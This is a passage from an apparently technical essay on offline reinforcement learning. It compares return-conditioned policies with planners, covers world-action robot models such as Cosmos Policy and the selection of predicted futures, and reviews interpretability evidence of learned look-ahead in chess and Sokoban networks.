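The same difference can make even the averaging rule, which handled the gambles correctly, choose the wrong action. Suppose the ledge in the earlier maze is icy half the time, and the logged robot had a sensor for ice. The robot took the ledge when the ledge was dry, losing 1 point, and otherwise took the corridor, losing 2. A system without the sensor will learn these averages from the log and take the ledge every time. It will fall when the ledge is icy, losing 6 points, so its average loss will be 3.5 points. Searching for the best predicted future and conditioning on the highest return both lead to the same mistake.

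A transformer that reads its own past actions can make a further error. Once the robot has stepped onto the ledge, its history contains an action that only ever happened on dry days, so the network predicts what usually follows on a dry ledge. Ortega and colleagues show where the error enters. If a is the action and o is what the robot observes next, the two ways of updating are

observing: p(dry | a, o) ∝ p(dry) · p(a | dry) · p(o | dry, a)

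setting: p(dry | do(a), o) ∝ p(dry) · p(o | dry, a)

The extra factor in the first line treats the choice of action as evidence about the ice. This is right only if the actor can sense the ice. A system that sets its own actions should learn about the ice only from their effects.

Chen and colleagues suspected that a few seconds of play history help the Decision Transformer identify which policy produced the data. At decision time, the network may be identifying a policy from moves it selected itself.

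A requested return can mislead in the same way. In the log, a high return is evidence that hidden conditions were favourable. When an engineer types in a high return, it is not evidence about those conditions, but the network still processes it as if it had been observed. Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason that conditioning on a goal does not work in general.

The problem goes away if the system observes everything that influenced both the actor's choices and the results. Otherwise, the engineer has to know which variables cause which, and may not be able to learn this from the log alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists face this difficulty in most of their data, while reinforcement learning researchers have usually had a simulator in which they could try any action. With a fixed log, those researchers face much the same difficulty.

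### Can either approach join parts of different runs?

Even when outcomes don't depend on luck or hidden causes, the log may not contain a complete example of the best route. Consider a maze adapted from an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Some runs start at A, where the robot goes to B or to a dead end with equal probability. The runs that reach B then always turn away from the charger, so every run from A returns 0. Other runs start elsewhere, pass through B and continue to the charger, so they return 1. The best route from A is through B to the charger, but no run in the log took it.

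A return-conditioned policy cannot produce this route, even with unlimited data. Requesting a return of 1 from A is undefined because no run from A returned 1. Requesting a return of 0 sends the robot to B half the time, where it turns away again.

An engineer could raise the request to 1 when the robot arrives at B. A policy whose only input is the current position would then continue to the charger, as the other runs did. A Decision Transformer's input also shows that the robot came from A, and no run from A continued to the charger. This history makes stitching harder here, although it helped the Decision Transformer on Atari.

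Dynamic programming solves the problem because it works with individual moves. The move from B to the charger gives B a value of 1, whichever run the move came from. The move from A to B then gives A a value of 1 as well.

A planner does not stitch automatically either. If its model conditions on the whole history, it will predict that a robot arriving from A always turns away at B, and the right move will never be among the search's candidates. Stitching requires a model whose predictions depend little on how the robot reached B.

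Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a wall. In an easier dataset, some runs went up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. They compared the Decision Transformer with a simpler policy from *RvS* (2021), a study of policies conditioned on goals or average rewards. The simpler policy, which took no history as input, did almost as well as the value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely.

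They then added runs that went right from the start, away from the useful route, and the simpler policy failed too. Apparently, it had succeeded before by copying the usual first move, and the requested return directed it to the goal only after that.

### Search or value function?

In AntMaze, the standard test of stitching, a four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a distant goal. Janner and colleagues tested five combinations of maze and dataset. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8, IQL averaged 63.2, and the Trajectory Transformer, using IQL's value function to guide its search, averaged 84.0.

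The Decision Transformer scored 59.2 on the smallest maze, where simple cloning scored 54.6, and 0 on the other four datasets.

The credit each part gets depends on the order in which they are added. With the value function added first, it accounts for 51 points and the search for another 21. Janner and colleagues give no AntMaze score for the Trajectory Transformer with its own predicted return-to-go. They say only that such estimates are too uninformative to guide the search when rewards are sparse and distant. They also ran the planner only 15 times on each dataset, so a single success is worth 6.7 points. The standard error of the planner's overall average is about 4 points, so its lead over IQL is probably real, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

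Janner and colleagues suggest that search is less sensitive to errors in the value function than the usual procedure of training a policy to favour actions with high values. That is plausible, but a better policy might also use the values more effectively without looking ahead.

We can check this with a table that Lu and colleagues compiled for the four medium and large AntMaze datasets. It includes two diffusion policies that use learned values, DQL and IDQL, the second of which builds directly on IQL. For each policy, it lists a score from the original paper and another from a later replication. The table below adds the scores of the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer on the same four mazes.

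| System | Values from dynamic programming? | Generates futures when acting? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No | No | 0.0 |
| Decision Diffuser | No | Yes | 3.0 |
| Diffuser | No | Yes | 13.3 |
| IQL | Yes | No | 57.1 |
| IDQL | Yes | No | 75.2 (replication: 59.8) |
| DQL | Yes | No | 64.6 (replication: 80.5) |
| Trajectory Transformer with IQL's values | Yes | Yes | 80.0 |
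| Lu and colleagues' planner | No | Yes | 83.2 |

A policy can do nearly as well as the best planner on these mazes. The replicated DQL scored 80.5 without looking ahead, 2.7 points less than Lu and colleagues' planner. The two tests of DQL differ by about 16 points, as do the two tests of IDQL. Both differences are far larger than the gap between the best planner and the best policy. If IDQL's original score is right, a better policy also makes up most of the Trajectory Transformer's lead over IQL.

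Dynamic programming isn't essential either. Lu and colleagues' planner has the highest average in the table, and it scores plans with a critic trained only to predict the returns of recorded runs. Their diffusion model can presumably generate a route that joins several runs, and the critic then only has to give a high score to a route that reaches the goal. If so, the planner joins runs at decision time, whereas dynamic programming does this during training.

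However, Diffuser and the Decision Diffuser also generate futures and barely score, so generating futures is not sufficient. Besides selection, Lu and colleagues' planner differs in skipping time steps and using a transformer to remove the noise. It also plans only states, which worked much better in Lu and colleagues' AntMaze tests than generating states and actions together. Some of Diffuser's trouble may therefore come from controlling the robot's legs rather than finding the route.

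These comparisons across papers are rough. Janner and colleagues used version 0 of the AntMaze datasets, while Lu and colleagues' table includes published scores from different versions and test procedures. The two papers report identical IQL scores only because both took them from earlier work. Lu and colleagues also averaged their planner's scores over 500 test episodes, compared with 15 for each Trajectory Transformer score. A cleaner experiment would run one planner on one version of the data, first with a critic fitted to recorded returns and then with values from dynamic programming, and compare both with a policy that uses the same values.

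One way to help conditioned policies stitch is to relabel the training data with learned values. In the maze example, the move from A to B would get a label of 1 instead of 0, so a request for 1 would send the robot to B. However, a network that reads the whole history would still have no example of a robot that came from A and continued to the charger. Another option is to train the transformer with a value function alongside the imitation loss. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) cites one such system, the Q-value regularized transformer. Both methods use dynamic programming to supply the information that the recorded returns lack.

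Diffusion planners such as *ChronoForest* can build a long route from short segments that each resemble something in the log. The route can fail at the joins, where two realistic segments can meet in a way that no robot could follow. The reconstruction check in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* is one way to catch such plans.

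## Can one trained network be run as either a policy or a planner?

An engineer can run a network as either a policy or a planner if it models actions together with their results, and can choose between the two after training. The Trajectory Transformer is a small example, since it predicts a next state only if its predicted sequence is long enough to include one. Recent robot models that work from camera images offer the same choice. Researchers call them world-action models because they generate both actions and predictions of what the robot will observe afterwards.

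Running such a network as a planner takes extra time, which may be worthwhile only if the system can distinguish good predicted futures from bad ones.

### Changing a network's role with noise

In *Unified World Models*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on short action sequences and the camera images that followed them. They chose separate, random noise levels for the actions and the images, instead of the usual single level for the whole sample, so the network learned to handle every combination of noise levels.

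After training, the noise levels set the network's role. An input of pure noise carries no information, while a noise-free input acts as a given fact. With o for the current observation and o′ for the future one, the four roles are:

| Actions | Future images | Distribution | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Leave as noise | p(a \| o) | Policy |
| Supply | Generate | p(o′ \| o, a) | World model |
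| Generate | Supply | p(a \| o, o′) | Inverse dynamics model |
| Leave as noise | Generate | p(o′ \| o) | Video predictor |

Zhu and colleagues compared two of these roles on recorded runs of two simulated tasks. Within the length of each recording, the network succeeded 65% and 55% of the time as an inverse dynamics model given the real future images from the recording, and 47% and 26% of the time as a policy. But the policy succeeded in nearly every run when the limit was 1,000 steps, so the future images mainly helped the robot keep to the recorded route.

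A planner would not have those images, so it would have to generate its own. It would also need a way to score them, but this network predicts no rewards or values.

### Three roles in Cosmos Policy

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a network that predicts values. The team fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video generator on robot demonstrations without changing its architecture.

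The generator works on compressed video frames, so the team turns everything else into extra frames. To insert an action chunk, which is a sequence of up to 50 commands, they rescale its numbers and copy them until they fill a frame. After generation, they average the copies to recover the commands. The full sequence has this order:

current state, action chunk, future state, value

Each state consists of the camera images and the robot's position. The future state shows only the moment when the chunk ends, not the movement in between. The value predicts how well the episode will turn out from there, and its training label is the episode's final score, discounted by the time remaining.

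During training, a mask determines which frames the network receives clean and which it has to generate:

| Share of training | Clean frames | Frames to generate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Current state | Actions, future state, value | Policy |
| 25% | Current state, actions | Future state, value | World model |
| 25% | Current state, actions, future state | Value | Value function |

### Running it as a policy

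In the simpler mode, the network generates the actions, future state and value together. The robot executes the actions, and the system discards the rest. The system is still a policy, because it neither steers the generated future towards a goal nor compares it with another.

This mode produced the main benchmark results. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks. It used 50 demonstrations per RoboCasa task, while Unified World Models used 1,000 and scored 60.8%, according to *Cosmos Policy*. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, Cosmos Policy completed 93.6% of the work on average, compared with 88.6% for the best competing policy.

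The discarded predictions were still useful during training. The team removed them one group at a time and retrained the network for RoboCasa:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Full training | 67.1% |
| No separate value examples | 66.6% |
| No separate world-model examples either | 64.0% |
| Policy predicts actions and future state only | 62.5% |
| Policy predicts actions only | 44.4% |

Predicting the future state made by far the largest difference. The team used the same training settings throughout, so an action-only network might do better with settings tuned for it. On LIBERO, removing the extra targets lowered success by only 1.5 points. The Decision Transformer did not benefit from predicting states, but a network may learn much more from predicting a camera image than from predicting the few numbers that describe Hopper.

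### Does predicting a future first make a better policy?

Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that a system can predict a future and then work out an action without doing more than imitation.

Suppose a controller has observed the history h. It samples a future y with probability q(y | h), then samples an action with probability q(a | h, y). Summing over the futures gives

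π(a | h) = Σ q(y | h) · q(a | h, y), over all futures y

This is an ordinary policy. After every history, it chooses each action with the same probability as the original controller. The environment responds to an action the same way whichever system chose it, so the next histories also have the same probabilities. Repeating this argument at each step shows that whole runs do too.

The conversion also works in reverse, since any direct policy can become a predict-first controller by always "predicting" the same dummy future. Both directions require only that the two systems receive the same inputs and can represent any function. For a real network of limited size, one form may be much easier to represent than the other.

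Yu's next result concerns training. If both systems perfectly imitate the same log, the sum becomes

Σ p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

and p(a | h) is exactly what a cloned policy learns. At the maze junction, 18 of the 100 logged runs reached the charger, ten of them after a right turn. Of the other 82, ten also turned right. A controller that first samples "charger" or "no charger" and then samples a matching turn goes right with probability

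0.18 × 10/18 + 0.82 × 10/82 = 0.2

This matches the logged robot.

This result needs stronger assumptions than the rewriting does:

- Both systems learn from the same log, with no extra experiments, and receive the same information when acting.
- Both can represent the true distributions, and training finds them exactly, as if from unlimited data.
- The predict-first system samples futures in proportion to their probability. Always taking the most likely future, or generating several and keeping the best, breaks the equivalence.

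To reproduce the demonstrator's whole behaviour, the history must also include everything the demonstrator used to choose actions.

The RoboCasa results are consistent with this theorem. Fifty demonstrations are far from unlimited data, and Yu expects future prediction to help networks learn from limited examples. Small errors can also build up. If the two systems' combined errors allow a 1% disagreement at each step, their behaviour could differ by up to 63% over 100 steps under Yu's bound.

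Unlike a policy, a planner compares the consequences of alternative actions. The junction controller's two distributions are enough for this comparison, because Bayes' rule recovers the earlier value estimates from them: 0.18 × (10/18) / 0.2 = 0.5 for right, and likewise 0.1 for left. A planner that compared these estimates would turn right every time, using the same network and predictions.

The comparison is valid only if the log contains both actions and if no hidden factor, like the ice on the ledge, influenced both the choice and the result.

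A planner's behaviour can also be written as a direct policy, so we can't tell whether a system plans just from the fact that its behaviour can be written this way.

### Running it as a planner

To run Cosmos Policy as a planner, the team has it compare eight action chunks:

1. The policy generates eight candidate chunks.
2. The world model generates three possible future states for each chunk.
3. The value function generates five values for each future state, giving 15 per chunk.
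4. The system combines the 15 values into one score, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest score.

On the real robot, a chunk lasts two seconds, and the robot executes all of it before planning again.

To combine the 15 values, the system checks whether most of them predict success or failure, then averages only those in the majority. This reduces the effect of outliers but can also hide risk. The score is 0.9 whether nine values are 0.9 and six are 0.1, or fourteen are 0.9 and one is 0.1. When the disagreement reflects real chance, a fairly risky chunk can get the same score as a much safer one. Judging each gamble by its most likely outcome led to a similar mistake.

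#### Why planning needed failed runs

*Cosmos Policy* reports that demonstrations alone were not enough for effective planning. On the real robot, every demonstration succeeded, so the network had no examples of failures or the actions that lead to them. In a task where the robot has to open a plastic bag by pulling its slider, the original network could predict that the gripper would keep hold of the slider when it actually slipped off.

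Yu gives a small example of why more demonstrations might not help. Suppose the demonstrator always takes an action worth ½. A second action is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, but the demonstrator never tries it, so the demonstrations are the same in both. A learner that takes the second action with probability p falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and by p/2 in the second. The larger of these losses is at least ¼ for any p. Trying the second action once would show which world the learner is in.

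Running a policy on the robot provides trials of this kind, at least for actions the policy is likely to take. The team used 648 recorded runs, including failures. Of these, 505 came from its earlier comparison of five policies, with 101 runs each, and 143 came from Cosmos Policy attempting the bag task. In total, 244 runs came from Cosmos Policy and the rest from the other four policies.

#### Why there were two checkpoints

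The team fine-tuned a copy of the network on these runs, devoting 90% of the training to the world model and value function. They then used the original checkpoint (a saved version of the network's weights) to propose actions and the fine-tuned one to predict futures and values.

The team kept the original policy because the copy had learned from that policy's runs, so its predictions should be most reliable for the actions that policy proposes. A changed policy might propose actions that appeared less often in the copy's training data.

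One set of weights can therefore fill all three roles, but the planner in the main experiment used two.

#### Did planning help?

The team tested the planner from difficult starting positions on the bag task and on collecting scattered sweets in a bowl. Planning raised the average score, the percentage of the task that the robot completed, by 12.5 points.

Search may not account for all of the planner's improvement over the original policy, because the planner also benefited from 648 runs that the policy had not trained on. As a partial check, the team used the same runs to train a version that estimates each chunk's value directly, without predicting a future state. It scored lower than the planner, which suggests that predicting future states helped. Comparing the planner with a direct policy retrained on the successful runs would also be useful.

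Planning was also slow, taking 4.9 seconds to choose a chunk on eight data-centre graphics processors, while the direct policy took 0.95 seconds on one processor.

### How much could better selection add?

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much Cosmos Policy could gain from choosing among its own proposals. The study used the released RoboCasa checkpoint, without the extra fine-tuning on recorded runs.

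They saved the simulator's state at 48 decisions from the start of 12 runs across four tasks. At each decision, they sampled 16 action chunks, each paired with a predicted future. For each chunk, they restored the saved state, executed the chunk's first 16 actions, and let the ordinary policy finish the task. This showed which of the 16 chunks led to success.

Choosing at random would succeed 68.9% of the time, and a perfect selector, with access to every result in advance, would succeed 79.2%. Yuan and colleagues compared these figures with the success rates of three practical selectors: the network's own predicted value, the similarity of the predicted image to the current one, and a vision-language model's judgement of whether the predicted image showed progress.

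They later repeated the test at 64 decisions from all stages of a run. This time they executed all 32 actions in each chunk, so that execution ended at the moment shown in the predicted image.

| Selector | 48 early decisions | 64 decisions, full chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Network's predicted value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language model | 66.7% | 50.0% |
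| Perfect selector | 79.2% | 59.4% |

None of the practical selectors beat random choice in the first test. In the second, selecting by predicted value gained 1.4 of the 9.2 points available, but breaking ties at random removed nearly all of that gain.

Selection could affect the outcome at only six of the 48 early decisions. At 32 of the others, all 16 choices led to success, and at the remaining ten, all 16 failed. Across the six decisions with mixed results, 17 of the 96 choices succeeded, so random selection would succeed about once. Selecting by image similarity succeeded once, and selecting by predicted value or with the vision-language model never did.

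Choosing more varied actions did not help either. Yuan and colleagues picked sets of four or eight chunks that differed as much as possible, but these sets contained a successful choice no more often than the first four or eight samples did.

The predicted futures also looked very similar, differing by an average of 0.6% per pixel in a separate set of decisions. The study could not determine whether the images left out the important differences or the selectors failed to recognise them. To find out, researchers would need to compare each predicted image with the real image after the same actions.

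The perfect selector may also be too high a target. Suppose all 16 choices at a mixed decision had the same 17.7% chance of success. A selector that knew the results would find a success about 96% of the time, but no selector choosing in advance could do better than 17.7%. Yuan and colleagues used one fixed sequence of random seeds to finish the runs, so some of the apparent room for improvement may be luck.

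This study shows that generating several futures with the released network and choosing among them by the network's own scores adds little. That does not contradict the 12.5-point gain on the real robot, because that planner had learned from hundreds of extra runs and made 15 value predictions for each chunk instead of one.

### Can a better selector make planning worthwhile?

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, November 2026) reported larger gains for other world-action models. Its selector, WISE, sums three scores for each candidate. One measures whether the robot could carry out the actions smoothly, and another estimates task progress from the final predicted image. For the third, an inverse dynamics model works out which actions would produce the predicted images, and WISE compares them with the actions the network proposed.

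This last check catches predicted futures that look good but do not match their actions. In one example, the predicted images showed a banana staying near the gripper, but the actual movement pushed it away.

With four candidates per decision, WISE raised the success rate of a model called Cosmos 3 Edge from 6% to 24%. The size of that gain is uncertain because it reflects an increase from three successes to 12 in 50 trials. Selecting by the task-progress score alone gave 20%. In a larger test with another model, DreamZero, WISE raised the success rate from 75.1% to 78.3%, with 2,000 trials per method. Its lead over the next-best selector was 0.9 percentage points, about one standard error. Each run took about 3.5 times as long as without selection.

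A separately trained world model can also score the proposals. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MA-WAM* on teams of simulated robots and game characters. They kept a trained network fixed and either executed its first proposal or used a world model to rank eight proposals. Ranking gave a higher average return in 26 of 30 settings, and it beat a random choice among eight proposals in 23. The gains were largest where the original system had room to improve and the world model's rankings were reliable.

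Zou and colleagues' unranked system is already a planner by the definition used here, although they call it reactive. Like the Decision Diffuser, it generates a future for a requested return and then works out the actions. The experiment therefore measures what selecting among futures adds to generating a single one this way.

A robot can also switch between the two modes during a task. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a policy called π0.5 control the robot most of the time. They recorded 200 of its runs on each task, labelled them as successes or failures, and trained a value function to estimate whether the policy was on course to finish. When the estimate indicated that it was off course, a planner searched a separate world model for a few corrective actions, then returned control to the policy.

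Over 3,000 trials in simulation, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. Planning led to success in 369 runs that would have failed without it, and to failure in 102 that would have succeeded. On one task, the world model predicted that the robot had grasped a thin bottle when it had not, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

The results depended heavily on the value function. Crosby and colleagues tried a different kind on four of the tasks, leaving the world model and the search unchanged. The number of rescued runs fell from 211 to 152 and spoiled runs rose from 38 to 120, which left almost no overall gain.

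They also made the comparison missing from the Cosmos Policy experiment by retraining the direct policy on its own successful runs. On the same four tasks, the original policy succeeded 65.2% of the time, the retrained policy 78.2%, and the original policy with the planner 80.9%. Retraining requires access to the policy's weights and much more computing power beforehand, but it achieved most of the planner's gain without search at decision time.

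## Can a network that outputs actions directly be planning inside?

At least one network that outputs actions directly probably does plan inside. In a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found stored routes for the boxes, the connections that build those routes, and a mechanism that selects one route when two are possible. The evidence from chess is narrower but also strong. Nobody appears to have shown anything similar in a Decision Transformer.

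All of these networks still count as policies under the definition used here, which doesn't specify what happens inside a network. High scores can't show whether a network is planning, because it may act like a planner either by working out consequences or by having learned the planner's answers.

### Training a policy to copy a planner

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, applied amortisation to diffusion planners, training a fast policy to output the actions that a slow planner would choose. They call the method Habi, after the way people form habits. Training has four parts:

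1. The slow planner chooses an action for a recorded state.
2. An encoder reads the state and the planner's action and outputs a bell curve over a short code, z.
3. A decoder reconstructs the action from a sample of z.
4. A second encoder reads only the state and learns to output the same bell curve as the first.

The loss combines the last two:

loss = error in the reconstructed action + β · KL(first bell curve ‖ second bell curve)

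KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Training adjusts the weight β automatically. After training, the engineer can discard the planner and the first encoder. To act, the system samples five codes from the state alone, decodes them into five actions, and executes the one with the highest score from a critic trained to reproduce the planner's value estimates. The system is a policy because it never predicts a state.

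The planner in the table below is the one that samples 50 plans and keeps the best. Speeds are in decisions per second on a laptop processor.

| Tasks | Planner's score | Habi's score | Plain imitation | Planner's speed | Habi's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 164.5 | 159.9 | 2.8 | 1,533 |
| Kitchen | 83.8 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 2.7 | 386 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 80.3 | 61.0 | 0.7 | 908 |
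| Walking and running | 83.5 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 1,330 |

In Maze2D, Habi made over 500 times as many decisions per second as the planner, with no loss in performance. In AntMaze, the results varied by maze. On one of the large mazes, Habi scored 65.2 and the planner scored 80.0. Removing the critic lowered Habi's score on that maze to 3.8, but slightly raised its scores on the two medium mazes.

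The walking and running scores are odd because an imitator should not beat its teacher by much, yet on one Hopper dataset plain imitation scored 102.2 and the planner only 83.6. The diffusion policy DQL scored 102.3 on the same data, and Habi can also copy diffusion policies, so DQL may have been the teacher on these tasks. The mazes and Kitchen are therefore better evidence that a policy can absorb the results of planning.

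Habi's policy takes only the current state as input, so it would need retraining to pursue a new goal, whereas Diffuser can take a new goal after training.

### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in every position. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, spent 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

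They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the rating, expressed as a chance of winning, from the position and the move. To play, the system rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without generating any continuations.

It reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against humans in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs. The table shows ratings from a separate tournament between programs and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each program solved.

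| System | Searches while playing? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's ratings | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish with 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. But the transformer is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, and under the usual Elo formula it would score about 9% in a match against it. Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, gains 566 Elo points when its tree search is switched on.

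The transformer also has trouble finishing games from winning positions. When several moves all have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, it can start one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next move, and make no progress. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves in such positions, so a small part of the system's play relied on search.

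They don't know whether a larger network would close the gap, but a better design for chess helps. They acknowledge that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation.

In one of their smaller experiments, which held the number of parameters fixed, a network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. Each layer could carry out one more step of a calculation, so deeper networks might be able to look further ahead. They might equally be better at recognising complicated positions. To tell which, researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers.

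### Reading the future from a network, and changing it

The simplest way to check is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the robot's turn at the next junction while the robot is still in the corridor, the network may have stored a plan.

A probe might succeed for two reasons other than planning. It might compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations. The network might also contain the information without using it. Suppose its activations record the distance to the left wall, and the robot usually turns right when it starts near that wall. A probe could then predict the turn from the distance even though the network had not chosen a turn yet.

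To rule out this second explanation, researchers change the activations and check whether the action changes accordingly. If they replace "right" with "left" in the supposed plan and the robot later turns left, the action depends on what they changed.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of test on Leela's policy network, run without Leela's external search. The network learned from the results of an earlier version's tree searches, so it is another case of amortisation. It has 15 layers and processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square.

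The experiments used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. The question is whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that follows Black's reply.

First, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations from a single square into the run on the real board. Doing this in layer 10 for the target square of the later move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. The largest effect among 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

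Next, they looked at how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often connects the later target square to the first one. Cutting only that connection, out of the head's 4,096, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 together usually had a much smaller effect.

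Other attention heads follow the legal moves of one type of piece, such as a rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after the later move. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the log-odds of the best move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a probe could read the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

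Together, these tests make a good case that a future move influences the present one. But Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because they seemed to need look-ahead, and they make no claim about ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it did this varied greatly with the position.

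### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading out a move after each layer of the same Leela network, skipping the layers that followed. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer ranked another move higher.

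They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these failures and found much the same pattern. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and cutting the single connection again did outsized damage. The network still output the wrong move, usually because it ranked a quiet move above a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which makes sense in most games. They adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the failures. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain may come from more aggressive play, which suits puzzles, rather than from uncovering a solution that was already there.

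The external search that produces Leela's training data would usually have found the right move. When it was run, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to that move. So the policy network contains some look-ahead, but its output does not depend on that look-ahead the way a planner's choice depends on its search.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied a type of network called a DRC that learned the game by trial and error, with no world model and no search procedure. It has three layers, runs them three times per move, and carries its activations over from one move to the next.

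In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

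To test whether the network acts on these paths, they built 200 levels with a short walking route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never entered" and the start of the long route as part of the path. After these edits, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random edits of about the same size worked in 4% to 34% of cases.

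The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some levels, the arrows first trace a shorter route that is blocked, then change to a longer one that works. The arrows also become more accurate if the player has to stand still for five steps at the start. Bush and colleagues found that readable plans and the benefit from extra time appeared together during training.

They made their edits in simple, specially built levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The table shows how well they could read several kinds of information and how often editing each kind changed the action as intended. F1 measures accuracy, and a perfect score is 100.

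| Information | Reading (F1) | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Directions of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probes could read the next box fairly well, but changing that reading had almost no effect on what the player did. Only edits to the boxes' directions strongly affected it, and many of those failed when the new push would have got a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if any of the three other directions worked.

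The low figure for the player's directions seems to contradict Bush and colleagues. This may be partly because these directions matter only while the player is walking freely, and the test on hard levels also included steps where the player was pushing a box.

The same network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, even though it receives a small penalty for every step. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles. Its readable plan also improved faster during circles than at other times, so the circles seem to provide extra computing time.

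### Storing one plan or comparing several

A stored plan is a single sequence of future actions, whereas search has to compare several. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found strong evidence that the network has a plan but almost none that it searches. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the levels where the network needed more waiting time were not the ones where a standard search algorithm had to do more work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

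A follow-up by some of the same researchers changed that picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plans in a form simple enough to read without a probe. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them hold parts of future paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. By examining the connections between channels, they worked out how a path forms:

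1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and last moves next to the targets.
2. A mark for "right" on one square raises the mark for "right" on the next, so paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker connections allow turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

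Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To test the competition between directions, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route disappeared within a couple of steps, but both stayed after the researchers cut the connections between the two directions.

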